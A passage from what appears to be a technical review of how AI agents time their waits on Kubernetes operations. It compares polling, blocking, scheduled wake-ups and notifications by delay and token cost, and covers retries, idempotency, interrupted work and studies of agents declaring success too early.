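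The appendix follows another model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through 24 episodes and prints condensed versions of its reasoning. Its first guesses were 60 seconds for the scale-up, 90 for the restart and 120 for the image update. The simulated means run in the opposite order. The researchers present these guesses as evidence that the model can infer durations from the meaning of a command. The model expected a restart to take longer than a scale-up because a restart has to stop pods before it starts new ones. That reasoning sounds plausible, but an engineer could also argue for the opposite order, which is the one the simulation rewards.

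The first guess for the image update also led to a poor score. If the update took 35 seconds, a single check at 120 seconds would have scored exp(85/35), or 11.3, while checking every ten seconds would have scored 4.6 (lower is better).

Later the model misread its own history. Its waits for the restart fell from 90 seconds to 80, 70, 60, 55, 50 and 45. In episode 24 it took this as a sign that "the system has been optimized and is now working more efficiently". But the model had chosen these times itself, and the system had not changed. If restarts always average 45 seconds, all seven waits would be long enough about three times in ten by luck. The model then planned to wait 40 seconds, but a task that averages 45 seconds is still unfinished after 40 seconds in 67% of cases.

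The real risk was somewhat smaller, because the clock also runs while the model writes its answer. If the model wrote for five seconds before the sleep, the check would come at second 45, and the chance of finding the task unfinished would fall to 47%. She and colleagues deliberately left this writing time in because it varies too much to subtract. Sometimes a model writes for so long that the task finishes before the sleep begins.

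The model also dismissed evidence that a 60-second wait might be too short for a scale-up. In episode 6 it planned to wait 60 seconds but needed 75 seconds and three checks. In episode 20 it called this "likely an outlier" and chose 60 seconds again. In the simulated distribution, a scale-up takes longer than 60 seconds about one time in three.

Both mistakes come from a history that lists the agent's actions but not what the cluster did. A live cluster could supply the missing completion times for many operations, since pod conditions record when they last changed. If the prompt had included the true times, say 38, 51 and 44 seconds, the model would have had no basis for predicting that restarts were getting faster.

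### The case for prediction by the agent

She and her colleagues compare prediction with two alternatives. The first is a wrapper, code that makes the agent wait until the operation ends. This limits the agent to the cluster's pace, and developers have to write and maintain the code. The second is frequent checking, which avoids these problems but fills the model's context with near-identical answers, as the next section discusses. The researchers expect prediction to scale better because it relies on the model's general abilities and needs no hand-written rules.

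The best argument for using a language model to predict durations is that it can distinguish commands that look alike. A statistical estimator that averages all image downloads would predict the same time for a small base image and for a huge one with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on graphics chips. A language model can predict from the image's name that the second will take far longer. It could also look up the size of an image that the cluster has never downloaded, which has no history to average.

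The experiment doesn't test this argument. Each task has one fixed command, so a table of three average durations would contain everything there is to learn, and the agent has no search tool. The experiment also doesn't show that sleeping frees the agent for other work, because `time.sleep(60)` stops the agent's loop for 60 seconds, just as a wrapper would, and the agent has nothing else to do.

The researchers acknowledge several limits:

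- The simulation leaves out disturbances of a live cluster such as network delays and the eviction of pods to make room for others.
- The main test covers only the first twelve episodes of independent tasks.
- The two-phase strategy in the prompt is expert guidance.
- The regret score needs the true completion time, so it measures the ability and is not a practical recipe for training on live systems.

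They propose reinforcement learning as the next step, which would store typical durations in the model's weights. Research outside language models gives this some support. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained a "waiting policy", a program that decides where to wait and for how many steps, without looking at its surroundings in between. They applied it to simulated chores, such as cooking a soup that needs 18 steps. They suggest that adding such a policy to an agent that already works could let it make fewer decisions without performing worse. However, the soup's cooking time is much easier to learn than the time a command takes on a shared cluster.

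### How well models judge duration

Most newer studies have models predict how long their own work will take, rather than how long a cluster operation will take. Both tasks test the ability to estimate minutes from a description of work.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked older models to estimate how long 68 short tasks would take. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was almost four times too long. The models often estimated minutes for work that took seconds, perhaps because they had read about how long people take. In a second test, the models picked the longer of two tasks. On 11 pairs where the task that seemed harder was quicker, GPT-5 chose correctly only twice, which is worse than chance, so it apparently judged duration by difficulty. Kimi K2 may have done something similar when it reasoned that a restart is more complex than a scale-up.

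Current models do better, but still not well. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast their runtime on 222 programming, research and computer-use tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a time limit. Overall, all three agents overestimated their runtimes.

| Model | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical miss, as a factor | Average overestimate, as a factor |
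|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | 3 |

The last two columns help show whether an agent could use its past errors to correct its forecasts. Sol's forecasts are fairly consistently about three times too long, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable's and Astra's errors go in both directions with little consistent bias, so a correction based on past averages would help them much less. If an agent's forecasts for a cluster were as uncertain as Fable's for its own work, an operation it expected to take 60 seconds could easily take 23 or 156 seconds.

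Keeping to a given time is a separate skill from predicting how long a job will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for a set period, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested length, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. Astra is much better at spending ten minutes on a job when told to than at judging whether the job needs ten minutes. Similarly, an agent on a cluster can sleep for exactly 60 seconds when the operation it is waiting for calls for a longer or shorter wait.

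The study also asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. Sol's answers were typically within 7% when it could see the timestamps and other time cues in its record. Without those cues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's errors. On the remaining tasks, all three models were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The models evidently infer elapsed time from what they can read, so an agent's record should include the start and end time of each operation. A later section covers agents that fail to notice time passing between messages.

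### The same command on a busy machine

Much of a command's duration cannot be predicted from the command alone, however well it is understood. For *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues reran shell commands from coding agents' records on an idle machine. The commands typically finished about ten times faster than in the original runs. When they ran other busy programs on the machine at the same time, most commands took several times longer. Among the long commands, the ranking by duration under the original load had no correlation with the ranking on the idle machine.

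This limits how much a model can learn from a command's arguments. A huge image will usually take longer to download than a tiny one under any load. For operations of similar size, such as the three in the simulation, the state of the machines can matter more than the difference between commands. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, past durations helped only if they came from the same conditions. Near the end of a command, a history that mixed several conditions gave errors about ten times as large as one from matching conditions. An agent that learned its waiting times on a quiet Sunday should expect them to be too short on Monday morning. Storing durations in a model's weights would make the problem worse, because the weights don't change with the load.

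The researchers recommend reading progress while a command runs. In their example, a software build took 232 seconds. The compiler could name each of the 66 files as it started compiling them, but the agent's command hid all but the last five lines of output. A program running alongside the agent read the hidden output and calculated the remaining time from the file count. Across the commands tested, such estimates were typically off by about a fifth of the command's duration at the halfway point, compared with a third for the best method based on history. When 90% of the time had passed, the errors were under 10% and 80%, respectively.

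Pod counts give the same kind of information about a large rollout. If 50 of 200 pods have the new version after two minutes, the rest should take about six more minutes at the same pace. An agent that expected the rollout to take three minutes can correct its estimate on the first check. The agents in "Learning to Wait" could not do this because a check returned only PENDING or DONE. The experiment therefore makes prediction look more necessary than it is for a Deployment with many pods. The simulation is more realistic for an image download, which has no such count.

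Some operations give no sign of progress. In three collections of agent runs, Liu and colleagues could measure the remaining work for 38 to 51% of the total running time, and could get at least a signal that the end was near for 59 to 72%. Commands that wait for a remote service often show no progress until the response arrives, so the agent has only its estimate and a time limit to rely on while it waits.

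### Tasks that depend on timing

Two studies from October 2026 go beyond estimates and test whether agents act at the right time. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated smart home whose conditions change while the agent observes and reasons. The agent may have to run a device for a set period, look at the room again after a change, or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Of 15 tasks with timing requirements, Anthropic's Opus 5 met all the requirements on ten, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight each, a difference too small to rank the models. The software around the model also affected the results, since Opus 5 did worse in two other agent programs than in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

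The agents often submitted a schedule correctly, but the device was not in the required state at a later checkpoint, or the room had not reached its target by the deadline. An agent on a cluster would make the same mistake if it scheduled a restart for 2:00 and didn't check the pods at 2:05. Dai and colleagues conclude that an agent must check the effect of a scheduled action while there is still time to correct it.

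The other study, *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave agents tasks lasting weeks on a simulated clock. It compared agents that chose their own sleeping times with agents that set up scheduled jobs or wrote small watcher programs. On two tasks that involved operating websites, the self-timed agents sometimes slept through whole days and did far worse than those with scheduled jobs. On a forecasting task, the self-timed agents did better, because the scheduled agents woke too often and kept pushing their forecasts to extremes. In the worst runs, agents kept repeating one mistake, such as sleeping too long. An agent watching a cluster over a weekend could also sleep too long and find a failed upgrade a day late.

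In both studies, the agent picks a time without knowing whether whatever it is waiting for will be ready by then. An agent can instead wait for an event. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 completed 69% of 40-minute monitoring tasks with a tool that waits for a condition, compared with 56% with a plain sleep tool. Using the condition tool also cost about a tenth as much.

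## Polling, blocking and notification

There are six ways for an agent to find out that an operation has finished. It can run a command that returns only when the operation is done, check at fixed intervals, check at increasing intervals, set a timer and check when it expires, follow the cluster's stream of changes, or end its turn and have another program restart it when the operation is done. The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop and carries out its tool calls, is involved in most of these.

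| Method | Who keeps the time | If the signal is lost | If the job hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking command | The command, within the harness's limit | The command ends with an error, and the agent can run it again | The command waits until its timeout, or forever without one |
| Fixed-interval polling | The agent, or code acting for it | The next check finds the answer | Every check returns "pending" |
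| Polling with growing intervals | The agent, or code acting for it | The next check finds the answer, but later | The checks become rarer but never stop |
| Scheduled wake-up | The harness | The agent stays asleep if the alarm dies with the harness | The agent wakes, sees no progress and has to decide what to do |
| Watch on the event stream | The API server, which sends changes as they happen | The client reconnects and catches up, or lists everything again | No events arrive, just as on a quiet cluster |
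| Notification | The program that follows the job | The agent sleeps on | The agent sleeps on |

Polling is the method least affected by a lost signal because every check reads the current state. None of the six methods handles a hung job unless somebody also sets a deadline.

### Delay and number of checks

Suppose an operation takes ten minutes, or 600 seconds, and the agent doesn't know this in advance.

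| Schedule | Checks at second | Number of checks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 s | 30, 60, 90 ... 600 | 20 | 0 s |
| Doubling from 30 s | 30, 90, 210, 450, 930 | 5 | 330 s |
| Doubling, but never more than 120 s apart | 30, 90, 210, 330, 450, 570, 690 | 7 | 90 s |

The 20th check on the fixed schedule happens to fall exactly when the job ends. If the job took one second longer, the agent would learn that it had finished at the 21st check, 29 seconds late. The average delay is half the interval, or 15 seconds.

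With doubling intervals, the nth check comes after 30 × (2ⁿ − 1) seconds. The agent needs few checks, but the delay can be about as long as the job. For a 24-hour job, doubling takes 12 checks instead of 2,880, and the agent notices the job's end ten hours late. Capping the interval prevents such a long delay. The three schedules in the table score 20, 8.7 and 8.1 on the regret measure used by She et al., where lower is better.

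### Why the cost grows faster than the wait

A status check puts little load on the cluster but much more on the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. That includes every earlier "still pending" result.

Say the conversation holds c tokens (the pieces of words by which providers bill) before the first check, and each check adds h tokens. After n checks, the model has read

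nc + h × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. The second part grows with the square of the number of checks. Providers soften this with prompt caching, which means that they keep recently processed text ready and charge only 5 to 10% of the normal input price to read it again. Even so, re-reading made up as much as 73% of the cost of the agent sessions analysed by Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*.

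If an agent with a 50,000-token conversation checks a job every 30 seconds and each check adds 200 tokens, re-reading the conversation costs $0.23 over a ten-minute job and $214 over a 24-hour job, at the $0.22 per million cached tokens that Park and colleagues list for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The second job is 144 times as long but costs over 900 times as much. If each new check replaced the previous one in the conversation, the 24-hour job would cost $32. If the agent instead received a single notification when the job ended, the cost would be about $0.28, even though the cache would have expired and the model would have to process the whole conversation afresh.

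### The Agent Board pilot

A pilot from November 2026 measured this growth. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared table of tasks that the authors' company, Corvic AI, uses to coordinate agents. An agent that needs to wait writes a note on the board about what it is waiting for and ends its turn, and nothing runs for it until its next turn. When a job finishes, a second model, the Board Keeper, reads the notes and posts the news to the matching task, which starts the waiting agent's next turn.

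The pilot simulated this design with an artificial clock and job, and the job returned a six-character code. Every agent used the same small language model, and a run succeeded only if the final reply contained the code. The researchers compared five ways of waiting over five job lengths in 400 runs. With "naive" polling, the agent checked every 15 minutes and kept every check in the conversation, while with "stateless" polling it saw only the current status. The external watcher was an ordinary script that called the agent once, when the job ended.

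| Average tokens per task | 10 min | 1 h | 4 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive polling | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Stateless polling | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Notification by the board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 897 | 923 |
| Notification by an external watcher | 203 | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |

The fifth method was a tool call that stayed open until the job ended. It failed for every job of an hour or more, but only because the researchers assumed a 60-minute limit.

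The figures fit the formula. From 12 to 24 hours, the cost of naive polling rises by a factor of 3.7, close to the fourfold rise of a square, while the cost of stateless polling doubles. For short jobs, polling costs less than the board. Hunt and colleagues' cost model predicts that polling becomes more expensive than the board once a wait exceeds two polling intervals, here 30 minutes. In the pilot, the two still cost the same at an hour, probably because the board needs three model calls per task, not the two in the cost model.

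The external watcher was cheaper than the board at every job length and woke the agent sooner, after an average of 1.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the board. The researchers acknowledge this but defend the board for other reasons, such as its wait conditions in plain English and a record that people can read. An agent waiting for a rollout rarely needs either, because a Deployment's name and revision number identify the event exactly.

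The pilot used a trivial task with an almost empty conversation, so its absolute numbers are far lower than a working agent's would be. The cost should still grow in the same way, because the growth comes from how harnesses resend the conversation.

### When the message does not come

Notification uses few resources, but the agent depends on a single message. It can miss that message if the job finishes after the agent's last check but before it asks to be notified. The board handles this by having the Keeper go through the events it already has whenever an agent starts to wait.

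The Keeper can also overlook a waiting agent. On 250 simulated boards that each had a task matching the finished job, it missed the match on 9 (3.6%), though it never woke the wrong agent. A simple keyword search missed more than half. An agent waits indefinitely if its message goes missing. The same happens if its helper crashes, because the helper's task stays "in progress" on the board.

Even when a notification arrives, it may mean only that the work has stopped. Of 16 real jobs that agents at Corvic had handed to other agents, three had failed, but the board listed all three as "done" because the system set that status whenever a worker stopped, whatever its exit code. An agent on a cluster should check whether the job succeeded when it receives a notification, and should have a backup alarm in case no notification comes.

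After a long wait, the agent also has to know what it was doing. Hunt and colleagues tested whether a short note could replace the conversation. In the longest version of the test, the agent had worked through part of a 200-table migration before it went to sleep. When the agent chose what to write down, its note contained every fact it later needed in only one of 20 runs. When it was given a list of the required facts, its note was complete in all 20, and the prompt on waking took 639 tokens instead of 8,308. For a rollout, the list might include the revision number, the previous version and the deadline.

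### How Claude Code chooses its wake-up times

Claude Code has a tool named ScheduleWakeup, with which the model sets its own alarm between one minute and one hour ahead. Park and colleagues reprint the description that the model reads, as it stood in October 2026. Much of it concerns the prompt cache, which by default expires after five minutes without use:

- For outside work that the harness cannot follow, such as a deployment, the model should sleep 60 to 270 seconds, so that the cache is still there when it wakes.
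- If checking sooner is pointless, it should sleep 20 minutes or more and accept that it has to process the whole conversation again.
- It should never choose 300 seconds, which loses the cache in return for a short wait.
- For a test run of about eight minutes, it should sleep 270 seconds twice, not 60 seconds eight times.
- For background work that the harness itself started, it should not poll at all, because the harness resumes it at the end. It should only set a fallback alarm of at least 20 minutes, in case the work hangs or the notification fails.

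At the prices above, a wake-up with a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs about $0.02 with the cache and $0.55 without it. Four checks at 270-second intervals therefore cost less than one check after 20 minutes, even if the model writes a few sentences each time. The main benefit of the longer sleep is fewer interruptions for the user and the model. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, and writing to it costs twice the base input price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Claude Code requests this cache for the main conversation of subscribers who are within their plan's limits, which makes a 20-minute sleep cheap too.

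These intervals suit the billing better than they suit the timing of cluster operations. A rollout that takes five minutes is still running after 270 seconds, and an agent that then sleeps another 270 seconds detects its completion four minutes late. The description does include an instruction to consider how fast the thing being waited for changes, so a model that follows it carefully would shorten the second sleep.

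Alarms can also fail. According to Anthropic, if the process behind a background session is down when a self-chosen alarm is due, the loop stops, and the agent continues only after somebody asks it to. Resuming a closed session does not restart its background commands. If the model does not set the next alarm, Claude Code wakes it once more after about 20 minutes. Claude Code also deliberately starts most repeating tasks late, by up to half their interval and at most 30 minutes, to keep many sessions from calling the servers at the same moment, so an hourly check of a cluster may run 30 minutes late.

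### Following the cluster's changes

The cluster can notify a client of changes. The client first lists the pods and receives a version number with the list, such as 10245. It then opens a watch, a connection over which the API server sends every change after that version. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this way the client misses no changes between the list and the watch. If the connection breaks, the client resumes from the last version number it received.

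The API server typically keeps only five minutes of history. A client that reconnects later gets the error "410 Gone" and has to list everything again. The new list shows the current state but not the changes that led to it. For example, if an upgrade failed during the gap and a colleague rolled it back, the list shows healthy pods running the old version and no sign of the failed upgrade.

A watch that delivers few changes can run into the same error. The last version number the client received becomes outdated even while the connection works, and reconnecting may then require a full list. To prevent this, the API server can send bookmarks, which are messages that contain only a newer version number. Kubernetes' *KEP-956* proposed them after tests in which restarting watches put a significant load on the server.

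A language model cannot follow such a stream directly, since it normally reads, thinks and acts in turn. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system, tested on system monitoring among other tasks, in which several copies of a model work at once and see each other's progress, so that one can take in events while another thinks. Models could also set up such arrangements for themselves, though not yet reliably. For now, an ordinary program has to read the stream and start a new turn when something important happens. Claude Code's Monitor tool does this by running a script and passing each line of its output to the model. A sensible script for a rollout prints one line when the rollout ends and another if a pod fails.

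At large scale, both polling and watching strain the cluster. While training the language model INTELLECT-3, the company Prime Intellect used more than 4,000 isolated pods at once to run programs the model wrote. Polling the pods to see whether they were running put a heavy load on the API server. One check per pod per second would mean more than 4,000 reads a second.

Watching avoids those reads, but the controllers that Prime Intellect tried handled events one at a time. When thousands of pods started together, events queued up, and the system reported pods as ready seconds after they had started. If each event took two milliseconds, for example, the last of 4,000 would wait eight seconds. The company therefore bypassed the control plane with a helper program in each pod, which now messages the training software directly as soon as the pod can take work. The message arrives within milliseconds.

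Such a message has no version number that the receiver can use to catch up, so the receiver needs a timeout in case the message is lost. A single agent following one Deployment puts no noticeable load on a cluster, but a company with thousands of agents could run into the same problem.

### Tasks in the Model Context Protocol

Agents that reach a cluster through a tool server are also limited by how long a connection can stay open. Many clients and network components close connections so early that blocking for more than a few seconds is impractical, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The protocol's Tasks extension lets the server answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result, along with a status, a lifetime and usually a suggested polling interval. The client, which is part of the harness, then polls the status until the task ends. An earlier version had a method that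 blocked until the result was ready, but the July 2026 revision replaced it with polling (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| working | The server is still processing the request |
| input_required | The server needs an answer, such as a user's confirmation, before it can go on |
| completed | The tool has returned a result, which may itself report an error |
| failed | A fault in the protocol's messages ended the task |
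| cancelled | The task ended early at the client's request |

The last three are final. A task counts as "completed" even if the tool ran and reported that it could not do its job, in which case the error appears only inside the result. A tool that runs `kubectl set image` and returns the reply has also completed its task, even though the old pods are still running. The server's developer has to keep the task in "working" until the rollout is over.

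Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, a server must confirm that it received a cancellation request but need not stop the work, and the task may still end as completed. An agent that cancels an upgrade therefore cannot assume that the upgrade has stopped.

The server must store a task before returning its ID, so a client that saves the ID can resume polling after a lost connection or a crash. Servers may also send notifications, but polling is the default. If a job hangs, its task stays in "working". When the task's lifetime ends, the server may mark it as failed and delete it, regardless of the job's state on the cluster. Some tasks have no time limit.

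The client can do all this polling internally and give the model only the final result. If the model did the polling itself, every check would add text to the conversation.

### Do blocking commands scale?

The objection of She and colleagues that polling fills the context applies only when the model does the polling. Their objection that blocking ties the agent to the cluster's pace is right for a command in the foreground. The agent can do nothing else meanwhile, and Claude Code allows such a command two minutes by default and ten at most, less than many upgrades need. The same command works well in the background:

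`kubectl rollout status deployment/nginx-deployment --timeout=15m`

The harness resumes the agent when the command exits, so the agent can do other work or end its turn. The harness can track the command because it is a local process, even though it cannot track the deployment itself, which runs elsewhere. The command is in effect the external watcher from the pilot, and the model uses no tokens waiting for it.

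Blocking also leaves developers with code to maintain, but how much depends on the operation. Kubernetes' own developers maintain the command that waits for a rollout to finish. An operator with its own definition of "finished" needs its own script, which somebody has to update when the operator changes. An agent could write the script, but the script might wait for the wrong condition.

A wait written in code works the same way in every run, whereas a model may choose a poor sleep time or forget to wait. In the monitoring test at the end of the previous section, waiting for a condition also worked better than plain sleeping. With a timeout, a hang also wakes the agent.

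Prediction is still useful for choosing the timeout. A model that predicts a slow download for a large image can set a longer one. If the estimate is too low, the agent wakes early and has to read the status again.

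## Acting too early, repeating an action and stopping midway

A badly timed status check wastes some time or a few tokens, but the damage comes from what the agent does next. It may take a step that depends on unfinished work, repair the same problem twice, repeat a request that has already taken effect, or leave a job half done.

### Removing the old copy too soon

Suppose an agent has to move a database to a newer machine. It starts a new database pod there, which has to copy 300 GB of data from the old one. At 500 MB per second, this takes ten minutes. Without a readiness probe, the new pod may count as Ready after 15 seconds, when only 7.5 GB, or 2.5% of the data, has arrived. If the agent then deletes the old pod and its disk, the rest of the data exists only in backups, if there are any.

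If the agent deletes the old pod but keeps the disk, the same misjudgement causes an outage instead of data loss. The data is still on the disk, and somebody can start the old copy again.

Databases that run as a group can also fail when an agent replaces their members too quickly. A group of three usually accepts writes only while a majority, or two members, can reach each other. Suppose an agent replaces one member, and the replacement needs 55 seconds to join. If the agent removes another member after 20 seconds, only one working member is left, and the group can't accept writes for at least 35 seconds.

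Pod status doesn't show how much data a database replica has received or whether it has joined its group. The agent has to query the database, which can usually list its members and how far behind each one is.

### Repairing the same problem twice

An agent that checks a repair before its effect is visible will still see the original problem. Suppose a program needs ten pods but has only eight, and a new pod takes 55 seconds to start. The agent checks every 20 seconds and adds two pods whenever it finds two missing.

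| Second | Pods running | Agent's action | Total requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Adds two | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | Adds two | 12 |
| 40 | 8 | Adds two | 14 |
| 60 | 10 | None | 14 |
| 80 | 12 | | 14 |
| 100 | 14 | | 14 |

The agent adds six pods instead of two because it checks three times before the first new pods are running. More frequent checks make the error worse: if the agent checked every five seconds, it would add two pods 11 times, for a total of 22. The extra pods take up room that other programs may need, and each may open connections to a database that limits how many it accepts.

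If the agent instead sets the total to ten at every check, the later commands change nothing. Such a command is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as running it once. kubectl's scale command accepts only a total, so an agent using it can make the error only by reading the requested number and adding two. The agent should instead work out the total from what the program needs. Even then, setting the total to ten does harm if a colleague has meanwhile raised it to 15 for good reason. The next section covers this kind of stale state.

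Some repairs, such as doubling a program's memory limit after each crash, have no fixed target like "set the total to ten", so the agent has to keep track of repairs that are still taking effect. In the pod example, an agent could do this by counting the pods that are starting as well as those that are running. At second 20, eight are running and two are starting, so none of the ten are missing.

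An agent can also undo a good repair by judging it too early. In the earlier example of a crashing program, the agent repaired the database at second 320 and saw CrashLoopBackOff ten seconds later. If it had reversed the repair then, the next restart at second 610 would have failed too, and the agent would have taken that failure as proof that the repair was wrong.

### Repeating a request that already worked

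When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived or whether it took effect and only the reply got lost. Repeating the request is right in the first case. In the second, the result depends on the command:

| Command | Effect of a second, identical command |
|---|---|
| Set the image to nginx:1.16.1 | None |
| Set the number of pods to ten | None |
| Create a pod with a fixed name | An error, because the pod exists |
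| Create a pod with a generated name | An extra pod |
| `kubectl rollout restart` | All pods restart again |
| `kubectl rollout undo` | The version that the first undo removed comes back |

After a failed upgrade from nginx 1.14.2 to 1.161, running `kubectl rollout undo` once restores 1.14.2. The previous version is now 1.161, so running the command again restarts the broken rollout. An agent can avoid this by setting the image to `nginx:1.14.2` with `kubectl set image`.

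Servers can make other requests safe to repeat with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of carrying out the request again. This works only if the client reuses the key when it retries and the server recognises it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover when a reply goes missing. It ran each of 12 business workflows, such as a subscription renewal or a change to a database's structure, twice under the same conditions, once without a fault and once with a request that took effect but returned an error to the agent. Agents using two small models from Meta completed 84% of the runs without a fault. When the reply was lost, they succeeded in only 47% of the cases they had completed without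 the fault.

A plain retry, which repeated a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate effect in 53% of runs. Idempotency keys reduced this only to 45%, because three of the 12 servers recognised them. In three other workflows, repeating a call did no harm anyway, for instance because the database refused to make the same change twice.

The researchers then tested two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They did no better with plain retries, which caused duplicates in 66% and 51% of runs, partly because the study had retries follow a fixed rule that left the models little room for judgement. When all 12 servers recognised the keys, recovery rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. So the fix for a lost reply lies mostly in the server rather than in a better model.

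In this study, the software computed each key from the task and the arguments of the call, so it treated two identical calls within one task as the same request. If an agent deliberately restarted a program at 10:00 and again at 11:00 within one task, the second restart would never happen. Using a new key for each intended action avoids this, provided that the agent saves the key before it sends the first request.

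If a server does not support keys, the agent can read the result before it tries again. Sah and colleagues compared the methods on four multi-step workflows, with faults at three moments. The table shows how many runs the agents recovered, counting only those they could complete when there was no fault.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, reply lost |
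|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Read the result, then repeat only if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

None of the servers in these four workflows recognised the keys, so the first two rows are nearly equal. The third method gave a large gain for lost replies, though the researchers added it after the main study and four workflows are a small sample. Reading first can still fail if a slow request is on its way when the agent checks, because the agent then sends the request again and both take effect. An agent should therefore wait longer than the request could plausibly take before concluding that nothing happened.

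### Stopping midway

An agent can stop midway if it reaches a limit on steps, time or money, if its process crashes, or if the user closes the session. The state it leaves the cluster in depends on the step it had reached.

A common way to replace a faulty program is to reduce it to zero pods, change its settings and start three new pods. If the agent stops after the first step, the program stays off. If the agent pauses a Deployment and stops there, the rollout stays paused, and no deadline will expire to reveal the problem. If the agent bars new pods from a machine to repair it and never allows them again, the machine sits idle even though it is healthy. In all three cases the cluster is in the state the agent requested, so no controller will correct it.

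The middle column of the table above shows how hard it is to pick up such work. Repeating the call never succeeded after an interrupted change. Reading first succeeded in one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that the new version of a service already existed and went straight on to redirect the traffic. The other three failed for different reasons:

- In a Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and later Git commands failed because of it.
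- In a storage workflow, the check could not see a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.
- In a database workflow, some tables existed that the catalogue did not yet list.

An agent can finish interrupted work only if it can see the partial change and has a permitted way to repair it. In the Git workflow, the repair would be to remove the lock file after making sure that no other process was using it.

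Locks on shared systems usually expire so that a crashed agent does not block the others. But an agent that was only slow may keep making changes after its lock has passed to another agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, solves this by giving each new lock holder a higher number and attaching that number to every change the holder sends. The target system then rejects changes with an old number. A later section explains conditions that a system checks as it applies a change.

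An agent that stops at a limit may already have finished the work. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks in which an agent had to write or repair the files that deploy an application. The limit for most tasks was 40 tool calls. At the end, the graders removed everything that was running, rebuilt the application from the agent's files in a clean environment and tested the result.

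| How the run ended | Runs | Passed all tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | 719 | 516 | 203 |
| A limit on steps or time | 226 | 123 | 103 |
| Other or unknown | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 952 | 639 | 313 |

A limit ended 226 runs, and in 123 of them the files were already good enough. In those 123 runs, the agents had not declared the work finished, perhaps because they were still checking or improving it. Models differ greatly in how readily they stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved 95 tasks, but GPT-5.6 Terra hit a limit in two runs and typically used nine tool calls, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit a limit in 53 runs and typically used 35.

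The figure of 123 would probably be lower on a live cluster, where a half-finished rollout or a forgotten lock would remain. Ding and colleagues graded only the files, so these problems disappeared before the test.

### Declaring success too early

In 203 runs, agents made the opposite error and submitted work that failed. In 66 of them, the application could be built, but its programs did not start properly or did not stay ready for the period that Ding and colleagues required. In another 64, the programs were ready but did not behave as the task demanded. Some failures are weak evidence of carelessness, because the agents could not see the exact tests.

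The best-known classification of such errors is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it from records of agent teams at work and then applied it to 1,642 runs (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). Three of its 14 failure types concern the end of a task. The definitions below follow the short versions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), and the examples come from the nginx upgrade.

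| Failure | Definition | Example | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The agent stops before the task is complete | It reads "image updated" and ends its session | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agent fails to check its output | It reports success without reading the rollout's status | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agent checks a wrong result and accepts it | It reads the requested image and takes it for the running one | 9.1% |

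In a fourth type, which accounts for 12.4% of failures, agents do not recognise when they should stop. The FDE-Bench agents that kept working until they hit a limit may belong to this type.

These shares come from programming, mathematics and general office-type tasks with older models such as GPT-4o, so they don't show how often agents stop early on a cluster. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers a more comparable failure. It studies agents that work for different parties, and it counts it as premature termination when an agent submits its result while a request to another agent is still open. An agent that reports an upgrade as complete during the rollout makes much the same mistake, except that the unfinished work is a controller's rather than another agent's.

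*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for operations work. It applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, a set of simulated Kubernetes incidents, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs. Kimi K2 had more trouble with stopping. In its failed runs, premature termination was 46% more common and not recognising when to stop was 43% more common.

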